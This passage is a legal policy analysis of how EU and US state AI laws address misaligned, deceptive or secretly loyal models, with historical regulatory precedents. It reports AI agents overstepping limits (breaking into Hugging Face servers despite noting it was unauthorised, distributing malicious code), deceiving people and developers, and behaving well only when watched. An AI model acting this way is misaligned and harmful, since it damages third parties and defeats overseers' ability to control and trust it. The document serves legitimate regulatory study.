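The European Commission's first annual review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that most therapy chatbots did not fit any listed use. A member state and several other respondents had raised concerns about these chatbots, and the Commission recognised the possible risk to users' mental health. It decided to keep monitoring them and to see how well existing rules worked.

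The Commission could partly get around the first condition by listing a use in which misalignment would be especially dangerous. The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers only safety components, and several respondents to the review wanted it to include other systems that keep infrastructure running. The Commission could propose an entry for agents with administrator access to critical digital infrastructure, which would be a use in an existing area. The entry would cover misaligned agents along with harmless ones, but it would still miss the scheduling agent in an ordinary office.

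The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the comparison is with existing entries, which include software that watches students for cheating in exams. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives eleven criteria for the comparison, and several support listing a misaligned agent. The Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether people can override it, how severe and reversible the harm could be, and how many people it could affect. It must also consider whether the people at risk have less power or knowledge than the organisation using the system.

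Other criteria count against listing or are hard to apply. The Commission must weigh a system's benefits and ask whether existing EU law already prevents the harm or provides redress. It must consider how widely people use the system, but nobody knows how many misaligned systems there are. It must also consider the system's intended purpose, which is set out in documents that do not mention the hidden goal.

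Article 7's criterion on harm covers both harm that a system has already caused and "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, so documented harm is not required. Documented allegations submitted to national authorities or other reports can demonstrate such concerns. The investigations of the 2026 agent attacks would seem to qualify.

It is less clear that those investigations described the kind of harm Article 7 covers. The article is about health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas most of the recorded damage was to servers and company records. A lawyer could argue that such damage still counts, because EU law treats property and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights. Even so, a week of disruption at a software company is quite different from a wrongly refused asylum claim, which is the sort of harm Annex III was written to prevent.

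### How much the list depends on documented harm

The European Commission has so far applied a stricter standard than the wording of Article 7 requires. In its 2026 review, it wrote that a new entry needs "a demonstrable and comparable risk", and that novelty or public concern is not enough. It examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. One of its six categories covered hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm, and it excluded these from further analysis. It kept about 30% of the incidents for closer study, and roughly a third of those concerned the areas in Annex III.

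The review proposed no additions to the annex. Many member states thought it too early to change the list before its rules had started to apply, and the Commission stressed the lack of practical experience. That lack of experience is a sensible reason for caution about ordinary uses, where a few years of enforcement should show what is missing from the list. It is a weaker reason for caution about adding misalignment, because enforcing rules about recruitment or credit scoring will not necessarily reveal hidden goals in other systems.

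In its review, the Commission found that most AI systems for self-study did not pose a risk comparable to the listed uses, citing limited empirical evidence and a lack of identified incidents. But incidents would rarely be identified in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) example of an education system that covertly steers students, because the students would not notice the steering.

The review also shows how the word "intended" can exclude misaligned systems. One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing law probably covered the risks, but marked the idea for further monitoring. A ban worded this way would not have covered Mythos 5, which tried to distribute malicious code although nobody intended it to. That attempt and the other agent attacks of 2026 came after the period the review examined. The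 next annual assessment, due in 2026, is the first that could take them into account.

The Commission's method supports the common view that the list of high-risk uses is based on documented harm. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), published before the Act became law, Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue, however, that empirical knowledge played little part in the Act's design.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the list has two sources. Parliament and the Council wrote the original entries and could include any use they thought threatened people's rights. The Commission can add an entry only by comparing its risk with the risks already listed, and it has chosen to look for recorded incidents when making that comparison. If Grozdanovski and De Cooman are right, new entries face a stricter test than the original ones did. A lack of documented harm would then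 give the Commission, but not legislators, a reason to leave a system off the list.

In 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation, FLI proposed that a new entry should have to meet only one of the two conditions in Article 7. The Commission could then have listed a dangerous system outside the eight areas, although it would still have had to describe misalignment as a use. The proposal was also too broad, because any system intended for a listed area would have qualified, so the Commission could have added harmless employment software. Dropping the listed-area condition and keeping the other would have been more precise.

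The final text requires both conditions, as the Commission's original proposal did, but the legislators loosened the rules on evidence. Under the 2021 proposal, concerns about future harm had to be demonstrated by reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities. The final text gives such submissions only as an example and accepts other reports too. A regulator can consider this wider evidence of danger, but still only within the eight areas.

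### What a review or an amendment could do

EU legislators can change the eight areas. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the Act needs new or wider areas. The annual reviews are narrower, so the one published in 2026 did not consider the area headings. The Commission can also propose an amendment at other times if developments in technology make one necessary. Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it, but Article 7 would not bind them. They could, for example, create a ninth area for autonomous agents or write a separate rule that did not depend on intended purpose.

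Amending the Act need not be slower than using the delegated power. The legislators delegated the power to the Commission from August 2024, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 itself applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The July 2026 amendment took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption.

That amendment also contains a precedent for a design-based rule. It bans providers from selling AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Whatever the provider says a system is for, the amendment also bans selling it if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Both bans apply from 2 December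 2026.

Legislators added it after these systems were in widespread use, so it is not a precedent for acting before harm occurs. Its structure could still be useful for misaligned agents. A similar rule might prohibit selling an agent without adequate safeguards if its design and training make unauthorised access to other people's computers a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Such a rule would probably not have covered the unreleased model in OpenAI's July test, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The scheduling agent would be a harder case even after its release, because it behaves well whenever testers are watching, and they may be unable to reproduce what it does at other times.

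## What do laws on general-purpose models require about loss of control?

The EU AI Act and three American state laws place duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever the models are used for. Unlike Annex III of the EU Act, these laws and their supporting texts mention models that deceive their developers or escape their control. They require developers to look for such dangers, describe their precautions and report some incidents, but none bans misaligned models.

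The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the many systems that other companies can build with them, and the duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model. Annex III does not cover the office-scheduling agent, but the model it runs on falls under these rules. If the agent's hidden goal came from the model's training, the rules apply to the company best placed to find it.

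### Models without an intended purpose

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added the section on these models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

FLI had already asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. It argued that a law that regulated AI systems by their specific purpose would exempt the original developers and burden their customers, often small European companies that had not trained the model and could not fix it. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own, which pass into the products built on them. It wanted developers' duties to start during development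 and warned against letting them escape those duties with a standard disclaimer. In the title of a 2023 paper, Boine and Rolnick compared bringing general-purpose systems under the law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

By contrast, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper of November 2023 that the risks lay in the applications rather than the technology, and they preferred codes of conduct for the makers of large models. The RubyGems attack is hard to reconcile with this view, because the agents' application was harmless.

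The final Act sets two levels of duties. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further safety duties. This term roughly means large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that contain them.

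### The compute thresholds

Systemic risk is hard to observe, so the Act uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate this number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

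Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the EU's threshold. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

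The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the EU's threshold by delegated act.

The American threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. The model with 200 billion parameters would need about 83 trillion tokens to cross this threshold, instead of 10 trillion.

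All three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York originally defined this group by computing power, but its 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue figure instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

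### Do the state laws miss the newest models?

The higher threshold may already be out of date. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Whether the state laws cover those models depends on how the laws count computing power. All three include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions, now takes a good deal of computing power, so a figure that left it out would be little help in judging whether the laws cover a model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification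 by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning.

The two counts therefore seem to cover the same stages, and most of the 2026 Claude models are probably not frontier models in California, New York or Illinois. Some doubt remains because the statutes count the computation for everything a developer does to a "preceding foundation model". Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on training a first model, 1 × 10^25 on preparing it for release, and 3 × 10^25 on turning it into a successor. The successor's legal total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, although each stage alone is below it. If Anthropic left out any of these stages for some models, their legal totals would be higher than its figures.

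Anthropic itself probably remains a frontier developer, because a company qualifies if it has trained, or begun training, even one frontier model. Its statement covered only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thought the statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable using more. But the safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports concern only its frontier models. California and Illinois merely encourage Anthropic to report incidents involving the others.

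SB 53's one exception is its whistleblower section, which defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, with no minimum amount of computation. The section could therefore protect an employee responsible for safety who warns the state about a model whose dangers the company had no duty to report. Illinois's whistleblower section is narrower because the state's law uses its frontier-model definition throughout.

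The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations should cover more of the Claude models than the state laws' threshold of 10^26. The AI Act's recitals also count the computing power used to generate artificial training data. The state laws do not mention that computing power, or the computing power used to train a larger model whose answers a developer then uses to train a smaller one. The smaller model could inherit considerable ability, and perhaps some unwanted behavior, while its own total stayed low.

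LawAI recommends that California attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that had trained one frontier model would then have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including those still in training. This is a sensible fix for a company like Anthropic, but it would not cover a new company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they were.

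SB 53's drafters expected its compute threshold to become outdated, so the law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour simple numerical thresholds over tests of what a model can do. Any change to the definition still needs a new law.

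Another measure under discussion is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that companies use it to agree on limits. Kaplan answered that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and that limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. The boat that circled for points learned to do so through reinforcement learning, so a measure that ignores this stage would be a poor guide to misalignment. Measuring computation includes this stage but does not show which goals the training produced.

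### How the laws describe a model out of control

The binding articles of the AI Act do not mention misalignment. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risks can include, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives the details. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it, but Meta announced that it would not. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct,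 modify or shut down a model.

The code also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of model propensities includes misalignment with human intent or values, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. It also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. That description would fit the agents that noted their attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on. The list also covers less dramatic tendencies, such as making up facts.

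The code's phrase describes misaligned systems much more closely than anything in Annex III does, and it does not depend on how a system is used. It is less helpful for secretly loyal systems because it does not specify *whose* intent counts.

The American statutes define catastrophic risk by what a model does and the harm that could result. The definition includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also covers a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, under the same condition.

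They also define four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury; and
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

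The definition that covers deception is the only one that requires no harm. However, the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes do not define deceptive techniques or loss of control.

The exception for evaluations probably has a good purpose, since developers might run fewer tests for deception if they had to report every one that found it. The exception would not obviously excuse the agents in OpenAI's July exercise, which tested hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The statutes count only deceptive techniques used against the developer, so they do not cover what Mythos 5 did when it invented people to fool a software maintainer.

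California and New York both began with broader versions of these definitions that could have covered a serious near miss, and both dropped most of that wording. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists, among its amendments, the narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that New York's original law covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including from autonomous behaviour. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition.

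| Text | Wording on control or deception | Main safety duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (recital 110) | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model; a list of propensities | Assess loss of control; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | None of its own |
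| **California SB 53** | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"; "deceptive techniques" | Publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Same as California | Same as California, with a disclosure statement filed with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Same as California | Same as New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

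### Could a developer release a model it knew to be misaligned?

Suppose a large developer tests a new frontier model and finds that it seeks access it does not need and hides this from its supervisors. In California, the developer must have published a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight. The law does not set a threshold for unacceptable deception. If the developer promised in its framework not to release such a model, releasing it would be a violation. Otherwise, the developer can release the model and publish a summary of its assessment.

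The developer could also change the framework first. SB 53 requires it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not call the model safe if it knew otherwise. But it would comply with this rule if it honestly stated that the model sometimes deceives its supervisors.

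An earlier draft dealt with loss of control more directly. According to another California State Assembly analysis, committee amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The enacted law omits this requirement. It would have required only disclosure, so a developer could have complied by admitting that it could not shut the model down.

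Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* compares the Illinois law to American securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Illinois also requires an independent audit and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The audit should expose a developer that ignores its own framework. But the auditor judges whether the company complied with the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass even if its model had harmful tendencies.

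The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. This requirement is relevant to a secret loyalty planted by a rogue employee, but not to one that the company's leaders authorised.

European law goes further, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. Signatories to the code promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so the promise is partly self-regulation. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask for safeguards and, where necessary, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

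The developer in the example could therefore face serious consequences in the EU for failing to control a systemic risk, but not for misalignment alone. A smaller model that behaved the same way could stay on the market, and so could a large one whose provider convinced the Commission that its safeguards worked.

Penalties also differ widely. A company with annual turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million and applies only to large frontier developers, for whom it is at most 0.2% of revenue. New York's 2026 amendment cut the state's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the state laws' main penalty provisions do not apply to them if they fail to do so.

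There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, because nobody has a reliable test for misalignment. Without one, regulators could not apply a ban on misaligned systems, and the ban would either do nothing or discourage developers from looking for misalignment. SB 53's findings describe reporting as a way to alert the government when dangerous capabilities emerge. This works only if the government receives the reports, so the definition of a reportable incident has to cover the events regulators would want to know about.

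### What European developers must report

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a reporting form, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI *systems*, even though its section on models also uses the term.

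The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the legislators defined an incident as harm that has already occurred, although the Act as a whole is about possible harm. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance on the definition covers only high-risk systems, so it does not settle how the definition applies to general-purpose models.

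LawAI applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public evidence does not point to a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report that its agents had broken into another company's servers. The American laws define property to include intangible things, but a risk of property damage counts as catastrophic only if the damage would exceed $1 billion.

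OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The Commission's guidelines on models offer a legal reason to do so, because they treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, or copying them out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to report within five days a serious breach to which their model contributed directly or indirectly.

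Neither document binds the courts. LawAI defends the broader reading by arguing that incident reports exist to tell regulators about systemic risks, and that the EU's Court of Justice interprets laws in light of their purpose. A provider facing a fine could reply that a break-in without physical damage is not among the four outcomes the legislators listed. That reply would follow the law's wording more closely, although LawAI explains the law's purpose better.

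It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company has not released. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that the incident still fell under the Act because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. A proper report therefore had to include the internal model too. This argument is persuasive for the July incident, but it would fail if every model involved were internal. The American laws are clearer because they expressly cover risks from a developer's internal use of its frontier models.

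OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack. That is possible, but a clearer definition would not have helped if OpenAI had not noticed the attack.

Loss of control without a cybersecurity breach is even harder to fit into the EU's definition. A model that deceived its developer for months but attacked nobody would have caused neither a breach nor any of the four outcomes. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that providers must report when loss of control occurs or becomes materially more likely, including some near misses. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. This would encourage openness, but it might also excuse developers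 who took poor precautions.

### Rewriting California's definition

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, directs agencies to recommend amendments to the state's law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face breach. The order refers to AI agents that worked alone and together to defeat companies' security protocols. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

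LawAI criticises SB 53's present definition of a reportable incident because it generally covers events only after somebody is hurt. An agent could escape its test environment and attack another company, or a foreign government could steal a model's weights, without anyone being hurt, and the developer would not have to report it. The deception category avoids this problem, but it depends on the developer's judgment of whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and a company that prefers not to report can usually find a reason to think it has not.

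LawAI's alternative is to make developers report certain observable events, whether or not harm followed. A developer would have to report whenever a model circumvented its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, and whenever somebody gained unauthorised access to unreleased weights. These events are proxies for misalignment, and they are easier to establish than a hidden goal because an investigator can look for them in computer logs. The rule would also catch events that don't involve misalignment, since a model might get around a badly designed control by accident, but an unnecessary report burdens a developer much less than an unnecessary ban.

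Developers could still report a listed incident only if somebody noticed it, and OpenAI took weeks to notice its agents' message board. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by keeping poor records. The proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and add new kinds of incident to the list by regulation.

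At present, the office receives a "short and plain" description of each incident, and follow-up reports are optional. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. But the law does not specify how thorough those assessments must be, so a developer that looks less closely for signs of misalignment will have less to report.

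## How have earlier laws handled technology that did not yet exist?

Legislators and diplomats have often written rules for technology that was unfinished or barely on sale, including music recorders, missiles and laser weapons. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects several that went wrong. Others have lasted, including one that covers poisons nobody had invented when diplomats drafted it. But the successful rules had advantages that a law on misaligned or disloyal AI would only partly share.

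### Home recording and the MP3 player

In the early 1990s, American record companies were worried about digital audio tape. Ordinary cassettes lose sound quality each time someone copies a copy, but digital copies stay almost perfect. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The Act let consumers copy music for private use. In return, makers of "digital audio recording devices" had to pay royalties and build in a system to stop people making copies of copies.

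A machine was such a device only if its main purpose was to copy a "digital musical recording", which the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines as an object containing only sounds and incidental material. The definition expressly excludes objects that contain computer programs.

Digital tape never caught on. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player about the size of a cassette that held roughly an hour of music in the MP3 format. The record companies sued and lost on appeal. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) wrote for the court that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device because it could copy music only from a computer's hard drive, and hard drives contain programs.

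A lower court had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because a manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but thought Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. Diamond had submitted an affidavit from someone involved in the negotiations, who described the exclusion of computers as a compromise. Diamond said the computer industry would have fought the bill without that compromise.

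*The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes the failure to Congress's overconfidence about a single technology. Congress did misjudge which machine would matter, but if Diamond's account was right, a better forecast might not have produced a better law, because the computer industry would have had even more reason to protect itself.

Stock phrases about future technology would not have helped either. An early draft covered sounds fixed "by any method now known or later developed", words that Congress later dropped, but it applied only to objects that contained nothing except sounds, so it too would have left out hard drives. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 101. Definitions* already defined a "device" as one "now known or later developed". That did not help the record companies, because the gap was in the definition of what the device copied.

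### "In orbit" and the Soviet missile

The Outer Space Treaty came into force on 10 October 1967. It forbids states from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the earth". Less than four weeks later, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would go into orbit but not stay there (McNamara, 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*).

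An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and then falls towards its target. The new weapon, a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), would enter orbit only about 100 miles up. A rocket would then slow it and bring it down, usually before it had completed an orbit. The low orbit could take it past some American warning radars. The United States could not work out where it would land until the rocket fired, roughly three minutes before impact.

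McNamara considered the weapon legal because the Soviets had agreed only not to put warheads in "full orbit". The next day Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the government's space council, countered in a memo that an object is in orbit once it is high and fast enough to circle the earth, even if someone brings it down early. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats McNamara's reading as settled, but the treaty does not contain the word "full", and its wording supports Welsh at least as well.

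American officials also pointed out that they had no evidence the Soviet tests carried warheads, and that the treaty does not ban testing a missile without one. A White House memo added that the treaty was meant to stop states from stationing nuclear weapons in space as a peacetime threat. On that view, FOBS was a missile that would take an unusual route in wartime, and the treaty was not meant to cover such missiles. The treaty was underinclusive only if its aim was to prevent all nuclear attacks from orbit, and Article IV does not specify which aim it had.

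Diplomacy also affected how the administration read the treaty. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, State Department officials argued internally that the treaty was not limited to full orbits. The administration overruled them, largely because it needed Soviet cooperation to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) should not have surprised anyone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* describes Soviet engineers configuring the system in 1965 and 1966, before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature. The United States had studied this kind of weapon some years earlier and rejected it because it was inaccurate and could carry too little. Ground Based Space Matters' *The Outer Space Treaty’s Constraints on Certain Military Activities* (2023) quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk telling the Senate that the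 treaty dealt with problems "that can be described and forecast today". FOBS was arguably one of those problems, and the negotiators could have named it.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 explicitly banned "fractional orbital missiles", but according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, it never entered into force. The United States relied on better radar instead. DIA's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a chart from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, lists no such missiles in service now but projects 60 in China and fewer than 12 in Russia by 2035.

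### Black boxes and software

In the 1990s Congress expected digital piracy to resemble cable television piracy, in which people used a physical box to unscramble premium channels. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 therefore banned the distribution of tools designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the Act's architects, said Congress had drafted the provision carefully to target "black boxes" with "virtually no legitimate uses". But the text applied to any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof".

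The boxes never appeared, and pirates instead used free programs from the internet. Courts held that the Act prohibited people from distributing these programs or even linking to sites that had them. Earlier courts had treated computer code as expression protected by the US Constitution, so the ban raised a serious question about free speech, but the courts upheld it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts the provision as a failure because Congress banned more than it intended to.

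That is a fair criticism, but the broad wording is also why the Act covered the piracy that actually happened. A ban on physical boxes would have done little to stop it, just as the 1992 Act did little against the Rio. Legislators who wanted to ban tools for planting secret loyalties would face a similar choice. Broad wording could cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, but it could also catch researchers who plant loyalties in test models to study them.

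### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four expert meetings on the technology, the injuries it would cause and the law. It published the findings, but many governments still showed little interest.

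In 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as a major application. A US manufacturer was also about to produce a rifle-mounted laser for the army that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, credits these products with ending much of the indifference to blinding lasers. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban in September, and states adopted one in October.

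The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The drafters added the quoted words to settle a dispute over "specifically". American delegates thought it covered a weapon with several functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively" and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate insisted that a ban should not depend on one ambiguous word.

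Nobody suggested defining the weapon by technical characteristics such as its power. The delegates did define blindness with a number, a score of 20/200 on an eye chart. A specialist had told them that this score measures blurred vision and is a poor guide to laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a figure anyway so that they could establish violations. The delegates also added a description in words, because a non-specialist would not understand the figure alone.

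The protocol also does not ban accidental blinding by lasers that armies use to measure distances or mark targets, and it does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but others objected that it would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Even so, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) found that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. The ban came before any battlefield use, but its drafters knew what the weapons were and what they did to eyes.

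### Chemicals nobody had invented

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies even to chemicals that no one has made yet. Its definition, which the European science project ASSET reproduces, treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the Convention allows and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

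The Convention also lists certain chemicals in schedules. According to the WTO, Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk and have little or no permitted use. Officials use the schedules to decide what companies must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The general definition still applies to chemicals that are not listed.

This arrangement proved useful after the 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He was poisoned with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, even though they were not on any schedule. Its members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. Chlorine is still on no schedule because factories and water companies need it, but it counts as a chemical weapon when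 someone fills a bomb with it.

A definition based on purpose would work fairly well for secret loyalties, because whoever plants one has a purpose that the law could prohibit, whatever technique they used. It would not work for misalignment, because nobody intends the system's harmful goal.

### Cars built to pass a test

American regulators have restricted emissions "defeat devices" since the 1970s, when some cars had physical switches that turned down pollution controls at certain temperatures. EU Regulation 715/2007 defines such a device as any element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the controls less effective in normal driving. The regulation allows exceptions, for example where the engine needs protection against damage or accident. Regulators had therefore seen this sort of cheating before, but they could not foresee the form it would take in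 modern cars.

Volkswagen used software that detected an official test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, then switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the excess in 2014 when they drove cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

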